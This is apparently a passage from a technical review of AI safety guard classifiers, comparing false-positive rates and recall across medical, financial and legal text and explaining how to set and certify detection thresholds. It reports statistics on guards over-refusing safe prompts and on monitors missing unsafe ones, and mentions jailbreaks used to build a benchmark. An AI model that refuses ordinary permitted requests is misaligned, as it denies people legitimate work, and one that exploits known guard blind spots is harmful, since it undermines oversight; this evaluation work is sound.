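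Outside medicine, too, chatbot refusal rates depend strongly on which prompts are tested. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that safe prompts chosen for being near a model's decision boundary drew far more refusals than an ordinary pool of borderline prompts. According to *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a model that looks well balanced on one benchmark may refuse heavily on another.

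### The same guards in finance and law

Other guards rarely flagged the safe prompts that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged, so hard prompts alone can't explain its two results. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the higher rate in *POLY-GUARD*. They ran 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples in eight domains, including finance and law but not medicine. They extracted over 1,000 safety rules from more than 150 policy documents. The finance documents included reports from the OECD, the US Treasury and FINRA, which oversees US brokers. A language model then wrote five malicious and five harmless requests for each financial rule.

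The main results give each guard's recall and F1 score. When half the prompts are unsafe, as in this benchmark, those two numbers determine the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall

The false-positive rates below come from this formula. They are rough, because averages over many categories of risk don't obey it exactly.

| Guard | Finance: recall | Finance: false positives | Law: recall | Law: false positives |
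|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 74% | 0.5% | 51% | 1% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 1 | 14% | under 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 83% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |

Granite Guardian and WildGuard both do worse in law than in finance. They miss more unsafe prompts there and also flag more safe ones.

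Llama Guard 2 has the highest recall on legal text, but only because it flags nearly every prompt. Its F1 there is 62%, and Llama Guard 4's is 57%. A program that flagged every prompt would get 67% on balanced data.

Some of the other guards flag too little. ShieldGemma (2B) and OpenAI's older text moderation model caught none of the unsafe prompts in finance or law. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none in finance and 0.3% in law. A detector that flags nothing has a false-positive rate of zero, so an operator who tested only safe prompts would rank it first.

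These guards are also poor at finding unsafe posts on social media, where Azure's recall is between 11% and 13%. But they fail completely in finance and law, probably because their developers designed them to find hate, sexual content, violence and similar harms. Insider trading and forged evidence don't fit any of those categories well. OpenAI's newer moderation model has a category for illicit activity, and its recall is 9% in finance and 5% in law.

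Kang and colleagues' results also support the earlier point about easy and hard safe prompts. For social media, they asked a language model to make each unsafe post safe with as few changes as possible. For finance, the model wrote harmless requests directly from the rule, which leaves more room for the safe and unsafe versions to differ. WildGuard wrongly flags about 39% of safe prompts in the social media part of the benchmark, which is based on platforms such as Instagram and X, compared with about 1% in finance. The two domains also differ in other ways, so how the safe prompts were written may explain only part of the gap.

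### Different meanings of "unsafe"

Llama Guard's false alarms probably result largely from its own definition of unsafe content. Since version 2, its built-in list of harms has included specialized advice, meaning unqualified financial, medical or legal advice. A sensible request for help with a contract could therefore break Llama Guard's policy while complying with all of *POLY-GUARD*'s rules. Version 1 had no such category and flagged few safe prompts in either domain. The exam questions in *TRIDENT* don't ask for advice, so the category would seldom have applied to them. No one has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both sets of results.

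*TRIDENT* uses another definition, based on the professional codes of the CFA Institute (for investment professionals), the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association. Hui and colleagues used jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safety training, to make language models write 1,000 candidate prompts per domain, each meant to break one principle of a code. They kept only the prompts that all three annotators judged harmful. The annotators had relevant university coursework and had to score at least 90% on an ethics quiz, but didn't need a professional licence.

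One of the retained *TRIDENT* prompts asks for a memo telling a legal team to be extra aggressive in cross-examination. The benchmark classes this as a breach of courtroom decorum, which it may well be, but few companies would want their chatbot to block the request. A guard that allows the prompt makes an error by *TRIDENT*'s standard but may be following its own policy correctly.

Requiring unanimity makes the labels more reliable, but it does so by removing the prompts on which trained people disagree, many of which would probably be difficult for a detector too. *TRIDENT* also does not report recall. Two language models graded each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Hui and colleagues compared the average grades. Llama Guard 4 came close to GPT-4o, one of the two best models in the test, but an average grade does not measure the share of harmful legal prompts the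 guard would stop.

### A self-harm detector in everyday use

Benchmarks usually contain a much larger share of unsafe text than a real product receives. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) compared a self-harm detector's results on its own test set with its results on the logs of an internal chatbot service. The detector was a small BERT-based classifier that they trained on Reddit posts, with self-harm examples from a forum about suicide and safe examples from a forum for teenagers.

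On Reddit posts that it had not seen in training, the detector had a recall of 96%, a false-positive rate of 1.8% and a precision of 98%. A set of 20,000 logged prompts and replies contained 89 items about self-harm. The detector found 32 of them and raised 74 false alarms, so recall fell to 36% and precision to 30%.

The detector's false-positive rate on the logs was only 0.4%, lower than on Reddit, although Zhang and Ren blame false refusals for making detectors of this kind almost unusable. Its precision fell to 30% because self-harm was much rarer in the logs, at 0.4% of the text compared with about half of the Reddit posts. With its Reddit error rates, the detector would have raised about 350 false alarms on the logs, and its precision would have been about 20%. The drop in recall was more serious, since the detector missed 57 of the 89 self-harm items in the logs.

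Zhang and Ren suspected two causes: people and language models write differently, and chatbot conversations cover far more subjects than two Reddit forums do. To test the first, they had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate barely changed, from 1.8% to 1.9%. They argue that the meaning stayed the same, because more than 98% of the original and paraphrased pairs scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of similarity. But that measure may overstate how close the meanings are. In one of their examples, the paraphrase drops the sentence about the writer feeling alone, and the detector's label changes from self-harm to safe. Some of the drop in recall could therefore come from missing content.

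Their remedy was to collect the detector's false alarms from the logs, have people check them, and retrain with them as safe examples. They tried this in two ways:

| Detector | Self-harm items found (of 89) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| False alarms added as a third, "neutral" class | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| False alarms used in place of the teenagers' posts | 85 | 28 | 75% |

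Both versions are far better than the original. The large improvement in recall is surprising because all the new examples were safe. Perhaps the original detector had partly learned to tell two Reddit forums apart, and the new examples forced it to rely more on the subject itself. The new training examples and the 20,000 test items came from the same service, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. On a separate benchmark of user text from another AI platform, the three-class version found every self-harm item, but only 30% to 38% of its flags were correct.

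### Poor ranking or a badly placed threshold

An operator usually can't tell from a result at one fixed threshold whether a detector ranks prompts badly or its threshold is badly placed. More suitable training data might fix the ranking, while fixing the threshold only requires changing its value.

The smaller of the two Granite Guardian models has the better F1 score in law, 80% against 67%, and Kang and colleagues cite the pair as evidence that larger guards aren't always better. But the larger model flags far fewer safe legal prompts, about 1% compared with 11%, so it may simply have a higher threshold. If its scores follow two normal curves of equal width, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts, lowering its threshold until it also flagged 11% of safe legal prompts would raise its recall from 51% to about 86%. The smaller model's recall is 74%. Real scores may not follow such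 curves, but the larger model could easily be the better detector.

Kang and colleagues chose not to use scores because several commercial services don't reveal them and because the team saw no clear evidence that guard models' probabilities are calibrated. But even uncalibrated scores would have let them measure how well each guard ranks prompts.

The error rates at one threshold are sometimes enough to tell that a detector ranks prompts worse in a second domain, at least around that threshold. This is the case when recall is lower there and the false-positive rate is no lower, because moving the threshold can't improve both rates at once. WildGuard ranks legal prompts worse than financial ones, since from financial to legal prompts its recall falls from 77% to 64% and its false-positive rate rises from about 1% to 3%. The self-harm detector likewise ranks paraphrased posts worse than the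 originals, and no change of threshold would make it perform as well on them as it did on the originals.

When recall and the false-positive rate rise or fall together, the cause is unclear. Both fell for the self-harm detector on the chatbot logs, and a threshold set too high for that kind of text could explain this. Llama Guard 4 has higher recall and more false positives in law than in finance, so its threshold may be too low for legal prompts. LADE's results by domain include only safe queries, so we can't tell whether its cutoff is too lenient or too strict without also knowing how much harmful medical and legal text it catches.

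Azure's recall of zero in finance is equally hard to interpret. The service may rate fraudulent requests slightly more severe than harmless ones but still below the cutoff, or it may rate both the same. To find out, an operator would have to lower the cutoff and count how many safe and unsafe financial prompts the service then flags.

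## What happens when a threshold set in one domain is used in another

Researchers can distinguish a badly placed threshold from poor ranking by setting the threshold on one kind of text and running the detector on another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) does this for every ordered pair of 20 regulatory domains, including health privacy, money laundering, cryptocurrency and the content policies of platforms such as Reddit. The detector reads a description of a case and estimates whether the case breaks a written rule. This task, regulatory compliance, is close to content safety but not the same.

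### Twenty domains and 380 transfers

The detector in this experiment is a probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. Sadhu and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity separately over compliant and violating cases, then drew a line between the two averages. A new case's score is its position along that line, and here a higher score means further towards the violating cases. For each of 20 domains, they fitted the probe and set its threshold, then applied both unchanged to the other 19 domains, making 380 transfers in total.

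| Measure | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average, at least 0.79 in every pair |
| False-positive rate of a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7%, 26–31% at the 95th percentile |
| False-positive rate of a threshold set for 95% recall | 27.7% | mean 34.7%, 77–94% at the 95th percentile |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the classes | 90.3% | 88.0% on average, about 56% at worst |
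| Expected calibration error | 0.023 | 0.156 on average |

The ranking is almost as good in the new domain, and for a typical pair of domains the threshold works almost as well too. An operator who expected 50 false alarms per 1,000 safe cases would get about 70. But in one transfer out of 20, the operator would get at least 260. The false alarm rate for these transfers is given as 26–31%, and the range probably depends on whether the smallest domains are included, since one of them has only 16 pairs of test cases. Average accuracy falls by only two percentage points, so it is a poor indicator of this problem.

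A fairly small shift in scores can raise the false-positive rate. If scores are normally distributed and the threshold is unchanged, a rise of 0.17 standard deviations among safe cases turns a 5% false-positive rate into 7%. A rise of one standard deviation, as in the invented medical example, turns it into 26%. If violations in the new domain also score one standard deviation higher, the order of the cases doesn't change, so the AUROC stays the same even though the false-positive rate is about five times as high.

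A single probability threshold can work across domains only if the probabilities are accurate in each one. Sadhu and colleagues converted the probe's scores to probabilities with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. The calibration error averaged about 2 percentage points in the domain that supplied the examples and about 16 in other domains, where it reached 40 at the 95th percentile. Using a single probability threshold would therefore have required fitting a new curve for each domain, which takes labelled data just as setting a new threshold does.

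### Re-setting the thresholds of existing guards

Sadhu and colleagues also ran four existing guard models on the 20 domains, both at their shipped thresholds and at thresholds reset for each domain. At the shipped thresholds, the guards caught only about 6% to 21% of violations. The table also includes a general-purpose language model that they prompted to act as a judge.

| Detector | F1 as shipped | F1 re-set on ten pairs | F1 re-set on all available data | Recall at 10% false positives |
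|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 | 70% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 | 53% |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.094 | 0.591 | 0.656 | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 | 33% |
| Prompted judge (8B) | 0.831 | 0.748 | 0.817 | 79% |

Most of the improvement comes from ten labelled pairs (ten compliant and ten violating cases). Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the guards' low F1 was mostly due to the threshold.

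However, F1 makes the repair look better than it is. Half of the test cases are violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.667, and Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier stay below that even with all the data. The last column is more informative. If the operator accepts false positives on 10% of compliant cases, WildGuard's recall rises from about 6% to 53%. Llama Guard 3 already caught about a fifth of violations with a false-positive rate near 5%, and doubling that rate raises its recall only to a third. Its AUROC is 0.749, compared with 0.908 for Qwen3Guard, so much of its problem is that it does not reliably rank violations above compliant cases.

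The judge's default decision already suited the task, and setting a threshold from ten pairs made it less accurate. An operator who resets a threshold using a handful of examples should therefore compare the old and new thresholds on the same held-out data before switching.

For these guards, the task changed as well as the domain. Their developers set the thresholds for harmful content, but keeping customer records too long breaks a data-protection rule without being harmful in that sense. Resetting a threshold for harmful medical prompts, where only the domain changes, might make much less difference.

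### Why the ranking held up

The probe had not learned to apply each domain's rules, so the small drop in AUROC between domains is not encouraging. When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from every case and refitted the probe, average AUROC barely changed, from 0.952 to 0.955. Replacing the rule with one from another domain made no difference either.

They then wrote cases that a detector can classify only by reading the rule. In one, a dormant retail bank account holds $2,500. The rule allows simplified checks on retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, so using simplified checks on this account is a violation. With the two limits swapped, the same case is compliant. On 200 sets of such cases, the probe, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard all had an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance. This is expected for the two guards, which never receive the rule. But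 Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and reached only 0.535. In a related test, replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the conduct changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it usually cited the right clause. A language model that reasoned step by step reached an AUROC of 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the cases are solvable.

The probe seems to detect a general impression of wrongdoing, which simpler methods can also detect. A model that only counts words, without access to the rule, reaches 0.896 on the 20 domains. A probe trained to tell good film reviews from bad ones reaches 0.914. Word counts alone score above 0.95 on two other compliance benchmarks, and Sadhu and colleagues judge four of the seven benchmarks they examined unfit for testing whether a detector follows rules.

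All 20 domains come from one dataset and share a format, which probably makes the ranking transfer unusually well. A description of a company fined for losing patient records sounds bad in much the same way as one of a bank that ignored money laundering. The researchers removed the sentence stating the fine, but the rest of the text still revealed the label. The nurse's question about paracetamol and a poisoner's question differ far less in tone than texts with opposite labels in this dataset.

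In a harder test, Sadhu and colleagues pooled eleven separate datasets, including seven content-safety benchmarks and the three parts of TRIDENT, the benchmark of breaches of professional codes. They left out each dataset in turn, fitted the probe on the other ten and tested it on the one left out.

| Missing dataset | AUROC when left out | AUROC when fitted on that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT finance | 0.737 | 0.837 |
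| TRIDENT law | 0.549 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.917 | 0.916 |

The probe performed no worse in medicine, but in law its AUROC was 0.549, no better than random directions in the model's activity, which scored 0.555 after the same selection procedure. If the scores for safe and unsafe text are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold with 5% false positives would catch about 7% of unsafe text in law, and no other threshold would do much better than chance.

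When Sadhu and colleagues fitted the probe only on the seven content-safety benchmarks, AUROC was 0.314 in law and 0.294 in finance. This is worse than chance, because safe text usually scored higher than unsafe text. The probe is simple and uses a very small model, and full guard models rank the same texts much better. But the result shows that good ranking across 20 domains of one dataset is weak evidence of good ranking on a different dataset in the same professions.

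### Attack detectors and ordinary users

Companies often want to ship one threshold to all their customers. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested this on a commercial detector of jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an AI system reads). Both work for Constellation Network, which makes the detector. They chose one threshold to maximize F1 with at most 1% false positives across 16 public benchmarks, then found the threshold each benchmark would have needed for the same false-positive rate. They plot the differences but don't give a number for the spread.

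Their other results suggest that the single threshold suits some benchmarks badly. Choosing a threshold for each benchmark raises F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% on BIPIA and from 74.6% to 83.6% on ILION-Bench. These gains probably overstate the benefit. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they chose the thresholds on the same prompts they then scored, and their table leaves out re-set thresholds that didn't help. The new ILION-Bench threshold also produces a false-positive rate of 7.9%.

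Some variation between thresholds is noise. When Goehausen and Sousa trained the detector five times on overlapping parts of the same data, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 itself varied by only 0.2 percentage points. They call this tight clustering, but the thresholds are widely spread. Probably few prompts score between those values, so the exact threshold hardly matters on this data. It could matter a good deal on legal contracts, clinical notes or financial filings, which they say their benchmarks under-sample.

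In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a detector moves from curated test prompts to real users' prompts, as nearly every detector does. They set thresholds for 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the false-positive rate on ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. Their main detector, MTK, compares the activity a prompt produces inside a chatbot with the activity produced by stored safe and malicious examples. Its false-positive rate on ToxicChat was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chatbot.

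Chance can't explain this, because a threshold set on only 200 prompts could by chance give a rate of up to about 9%, and most of the detectors tested exceeded that. Setting the threshold on an equally small sample of real prompts also gave a lower rate than setting it on Dolly. Part of the gap may be specific to MTK, because some of its stored safe examples also came from Dolly, which probably gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores. But GradSafe, a detector that doesn't use those examples, still had rates of 7.8% to 30.4%.

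When thresholds were set on real prompts, MTK's false-positive rate returned to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall over 12 kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. The higher recall had depended on flagging far more safe prompts than the 5% target allowed. A vendor who reports recall at "5% false positives" on curated prompts may therefore be reporting recall that no customer could get at that false-positive rate on real prompts.

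Small errors in the threshold can matter too. For one kind of attack on Llama-2, recall rises from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate goes from 5.4% to 7.6%. These attack prompts are nearly identical apart from their endings, so their scores are probably close together, just under the cutoff.

A threshold that produces no false alarms in testing can still fail on new tasks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examined a guardrail for AI agents based on text similarity. At the chosen threshold, it raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. With new task templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from the first model and 69 of 192 from the second. Zero alarms in 192 replies suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 1.6%, but only for replies similar to those tested. The threshold had also already reduced the number of real problems the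 guardrail caught on the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that guards at their shipped thresholds flagged hard safe prompts much more often than easy ones. WildGuard flagged 0.3% of ordinary instructions, 1.2% of the safe prompts in the XSTest benchmark, and 75% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. Qwen3Guard flagged 0.1%, 5.6% and 57% of the same prompts.

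### When the false-positive rate recovers but the detector doesn't

Setting a new threshold on safe text from the new domain can make a useless detector appear to work again. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, encountered this problem with models that read both images and text. In their task, whether a request is safe depends on the image. For example, asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but unsafe if the food is spoiled.

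Probes trained on the MSSBench benchmark, with a threshold set for 5% false positives, had false-positive rates between 55.0% and 79.5% when both the probe and the threshold were applied to VSCBench. In the opposite direction, the rates were between 1.7% and 13.6%. The tests covered four depths in each of two models, which gives 16 combinations across both directions. How much the false-positive rate changes between two datasets can therefore depend on which one is used to train the probe and set the threshold.

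Zhang and colleagues set new thresholds using safe examples from the target benchmark, which brought the false-positive rate to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This was inevitable because they measured the rate on the same examples. The results on unsafe requests are more informative. AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, and average recall was between 6% and 14%, compared with 5% for a program that flagged 5% of requests at random.

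Choosing the threshold using the test labels raised recall to only 7–15%, while probes trained on the target benchmark reached 34–89%. An operator who looked only at false positives would have concluded that a new threshold fixed the problem, but the detector needed new training data.

The benchmarks probably explain much of the collapse. In both, the images alone predict the labels fairly well, so a probe can learn what the unsafe pictures in one collection look like without learning how a request and a picture combine. TRIDENT has a similar weakness. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts separate its safe and unsafe texts almost perfectly, because the unsafe ones are requests and the safe ones read like advice.

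### Short texts and long ones

Thresholds for detecting AI-written text also fail to transfer. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, divided texts by length instead of subject. They set each detector's threshold to wrongly flag 5% of 200-token human passages, then applied it to 10-token passages. Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a passage is to two language models, wrongly flagged 29.4% of the shorter human passages. A detector based on log-likelihood flagged 1.0%.

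Length is a useful test case because the mathematics predicts both errors. Suppose a detector's score is an average over the tokens in a passage. The average of a few tokens varies more than the average of many, and its standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the length. A threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the human mean at 200 tokens is therefore only 1.645 × √(10/200), or 0.37, standard deviations above it at 10 tokens. In general, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and a threshold set for 5% at 200 tokens,

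false-positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(1.645 × √(n/200))

At 10 tokens, the square-root rule gives 36%. The measured rate for Binoculars is lower. A normal curve fitted to its scores at each length predicts 29%, so the gap arises mainly because its scores spread out less on short passages than the rule assumes.

The formula assumes that human text has the same average score at every length, which is true of Binoculars but not of the log-likelihood detector. Language models predict the opening words of a passage poorly because they have little context, so the average log-likelihood of human text falls from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10. That is far below the threshold, so the detector flags almost nothing and its recall on AI-written text drops.

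Janga and Zhan then set a separate threshold for each length. Over 300 random splits of the data, the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.0% for every detector at every length. But short texts contain less evidence, and a better threshold can't make up for that. Binoculars caught 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. Their system can withhold verdicts at any length where recall is too low, and with a minimum recall of 80%, it would have withheld them at every length they tested.

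Each of those thresholds still covered three sources of text. At 50 tokens, the log-likelihood detector's false-positive rate was 4.9% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news articles. Similarly, an operator who sets one threshold on pooled medical, financial and legal text could get an overall false-positive rate that is correct for the pool but differs from the rate in each of the three domains.

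A two-density detector's threshold could also transfer poorly between domains whose texts differ in length. The log density of a text is a sum over its tokens, so both log densities, and usually the difference between them, grow in magnitude with length. A threshold that suits one-line medical questions may not suit ten-page contracts, even if the contracts are no more suspicious per word.

### Medicine, finance and law

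Given these experiments, an operator can't safely assume that a false-positive rate will stay the same in a new domain, even if the AUROC does. The experiments also suggest that the operator can't predict whether the rate will rise or fall without scoring some safe text from that domain. Safe text is enough to correct the false-positive rate, but checking whether the detector still catches unsafe text requires unsafe examples as well.

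None of the experiments moved a content-safety threshold between medicine, finance and law. The closest evidence is the AUROC of four guards on the three parts of TRIDENT, which Sadhu and colleagues measured without moving any thresholds between them:

| Guard | Finance | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.837 | 0.778 | 0.896 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.874 | 0.781 | 0.967 |
| HarmBench classifier (7B) | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.894 |
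| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 0.854 | 0.774 | 0.946 |

All four classifiers perform best on medical text and worst on legal text, though the HarmBench classifier does almost equally well on law and finance. If Qwen3Guard's scores followed normal curves of equal width, setting a separate threshold in each domain for 5% false positives would catch about 74% of unsafe text in medicine, 44% in finance and 28% in law. Equal false-positive rates would therefore leave users in law with much weaker protection than users in medicine.

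Those estimates are rough. The guards scored each text as a chatbot's reply, and when WildGuard scored the same texts as user prompts, its AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.60. The ranking may also reflect shortcuts in TRIDENT more than knowledge of law. A word-counting model trained on the other ten datasets reached 0.865 on the legal texts, higher than any of the guards.

The missing experiment would take little extra computation, since the guards' scores on all three domains already exist. But the portions of TRIDENT that Sadhu and colleagues set aside for validation contain only 80 to 120 safe texts per domain, so a threshold for 5% false positives would depend on the four to six safe texts with the highest scores.

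## How to set a threshold for each domain and how much data it takes

If a threshold flags none of 100 safe texts from a domain, the operator can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than 3% of safe inputs in that domain. Each of TRIDENT's validation sets contains about that many safe texts. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 safe texts. More are needed if the threshold flags some of them, or if the operator wants guarantees for several domains at once.

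### The procedure

1. Define the domains, and fix the rule that assigns an input to one of them.
2. Collect recent safe and unsafe inputs from each domain, and label them under that domain's policy.
3. Divide each domain's examples into a calibration set and a test set.
4. Choose a target, such as a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and a level of confidence.
5. Set the threshold on the calibration set.
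6. Count the errors on the test set, which nobody has used until then.
7. Set the threshold again when the detector, the product or its users change.

Collecting safe examples takes little labelling. Where 0.1% of inputs are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 contains about one unsafe input. The operator can find it by labelling only the 50 or so inputs with the highest scores, because inputs that score far below a 1% threshold don't affect where it goes.

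If one input in 1,000 is unsafe, a random sample needs about 100,000 inputs to include 100 unsafe ones. Many operators will look for unsafe inputs among the high scores instead, but this mostly finds those the detector already catches, so the measured recall comes out too high. Even a random sample with 100 unsafe inputs gives an imprecise estimate. If the detector misses 20 of them, the measured recall is 80%, but the true recall could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence.

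If near-copies of an example fall on both sides of the split, the test partly measures whether the detector recognizes prompts it has seen. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware AI, describes keeping a harmful prompt, its harmless counterpart and all their translations on the same side. The formulas below assume that examples are independent and resemble the inputs the detector will receive, so 300 prompts from ten users provide less information than 300 prompts from 300 users.

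### A threshold from safe scores

Suppose the operator has scores for n safe inputs from one domain and wants a false-positive rate of α. Conformal calibration puts the threshold at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, this is the 991st smallest, so nine calibration inputs score above it.

If the next safe input comes from the same source as the other 1,000, then by symmetry it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false positive is 10/1,001, or just under 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

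This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator could draw. With 1,000 examples, about 46% of sets give a threshold whose actual false-positive rate is above 1%, and 5% give a rate above about 1.6%. With 99 examples, the fewest that allow a 1% target, 5% of sets give a rate above about 3%. An operator draws only one set, so a hospital whose set gives a high rate will have that rate for as long as it keeps the threshold.

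To be confident about the set in hand, the operator has to leave fewer scores above the threshold. Let q be the score that exactly a share α of all safe inputs exceed. If the threshold is the (k + 1)th highest calibration score, it falls below q only when at most k calibration inputs score above q. The number that do so follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true false-positive rate > α) = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k)

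The operator chooses the largest k that keeps this probability at or below 5%. With 299 examples and k = 0, the probability is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. With 298 examples it is slightly over 5%, so 299 is the minimum.

| Safe examples | Scores above the threshold for 1% on average | Scores above the threshold for 1% with 95% confidence | Average true rate under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | not possible | – |
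| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 5,000 | 49 | 38 | 0.78% |

The stricter rule lowers recall, especially with little data. In the invented medical domain, where the safe and unsafe scores are two standard deviations apart, a threshold with a false-positive rate of exactly 1% catches 37% of unsafe prompts. With 299 calibration examples, the stricter rule's false-positive rate averages 0.33%, and a threshold at that rate catches about 24%. At 0.78%, it catches about 34%. More calibration data brings the rate closer to 1%, which improves recall even though the detector stays the same.

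Neither rule works well when most scores are identical. If a guard gives a score of 1 to more than 1% of safe prompts, both rules will usually put the threshold at 1, and no prompt can score above it.

### Checking the threshold on new examples

The binomial rule's guarantee no longer holds if operators try several detectors or adjust a threshold after seeing the results, as they often do. A test on data they haven't used is still valid, whatever they did before.

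The usual tool is the Clopper-Pearson bound. If the threshold flags k of n new safe examples, the upper bound on its true false-positive rate is the value u that satisfies

P(Bin(n, u) ≤ k) = 0.05

With no flags, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is just under 1% for 299 examples. Establishing the same limit takes 473 examples with one flag and 628 with two.

A good threshold can easily fail this test. If its true false-positive rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 299 safe examples. An operator who wants such a threshold to have an 80% chance of passing needs about 1,940 examples, with up to 12 flags allowed. Planning for 299 examples makes sense only if the true rate is likely to be far below the permitted rate. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing is 74%.

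The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers every threshold at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured false-positive rate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate at all of them. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. This is useless for a 1% target, because even a threshold that flagged nothing could have a true rate of 4.3% as far as this bound can tell. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the Clopper-Pearson bound in the same situation is 0.3%. Reducing the margin to one point takes more than 18,000 examples. The inequality is more useful for drawing a whole ROC curve, or for telling a recall of 60% from one of 80%.

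### Limiting the unsafe share of what gets through

Some operators care most about the share of allowed inputs that are unsafe, known as the false omission rate. This is harder to control than the false-positive rate because it can go up or down as the threshold moves. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, control it with a method called Learn-then-Test. (System One models return a decision score directly instead of writing text.)

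The operator first lists candidate thresholds in a fixed order, without looking at the calibration data. It makes sense to begin with the lowest, which lets the least through. For each threshold, the operator counts the N calibration inputs it would allow and the K unsafe ones among them. The next step is to compute how likely K or fewer would be if the true unsafe share were exactly the limit α:

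p = P(Bin(N, α) ≤ K)

If p is at most δ, the threshold passes and the operator tries the next one. The search stops at the first failure, and the operator uses the most permissive threshold that passed. Trying many thresholds doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the operator can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

If the allowed inputs include no unsafe ones, p is (1 − α)^N. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, N must therefore be at least 45, and for a 10% limit at least 22. Those are allowed inputs, so the calibration set itself has to be larger. (For a false-positive rate, which can only rise as the threshold falls, the same search gives essentially the binomial rule described above.)

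Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold on six datasets. Four of the datasets involve content moderation or attacks on AI systems, and two involve ranking search results. One method, the naive rule, treats the score as the true risk and sets the threshold equal to the risk limit. Another, the empirical rule, uses the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. They tested six limits, from 5% to 50%, on 47 model-dataset pairs.

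| Rule | Cases with a measurable result (of 282) | Cases over the limit on test data | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points |
| Learn-then-Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points |

The empirical rule exceeds the limit about half the time because it sets the threshold where the risk measured on the calibration data just reaches the limit, and the true risk is about as likely to be above that level as below it. These violations are small, but the naive rule can exceed the limit by a wide margin. With a 15% limit on the Aegis moderation dataset, one model using the naive rule accepted 95% of safe prompts, but 61% of all the prompts it accepted were unsafe, only slightly less than the 67% in the whole dataset.

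The naive rule can also be too strict. For a model called Jev on the WildGuardMix dataset, the naive rule accepted 69% of safe prompts at the same limit, while Learn-then-Test accepted 97%, with a risk of 12.8%.

Learn-then-Test often returns no threshold. At the 5% limit, it returned one for only 10 of the 47 pairs, using calibration sets of 250 to about 1,050 examples.

A limit on the false omission rate means little without the base rate. Between 44% and 67% of the test inputs in the four safety datasets are unsafe. In a product where only 0.1% of inputs are unsafe, an operator could allow everything and still meet a 5% limit. A meaningful limit there must be well below 0.1%, and certifying even 0.1% at 90% confidence takes at least 2,302 allowed inputs, none of them unsafe. For most products, targets for recall and the false-positive rate are more informative.

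### Calibrating the scores first

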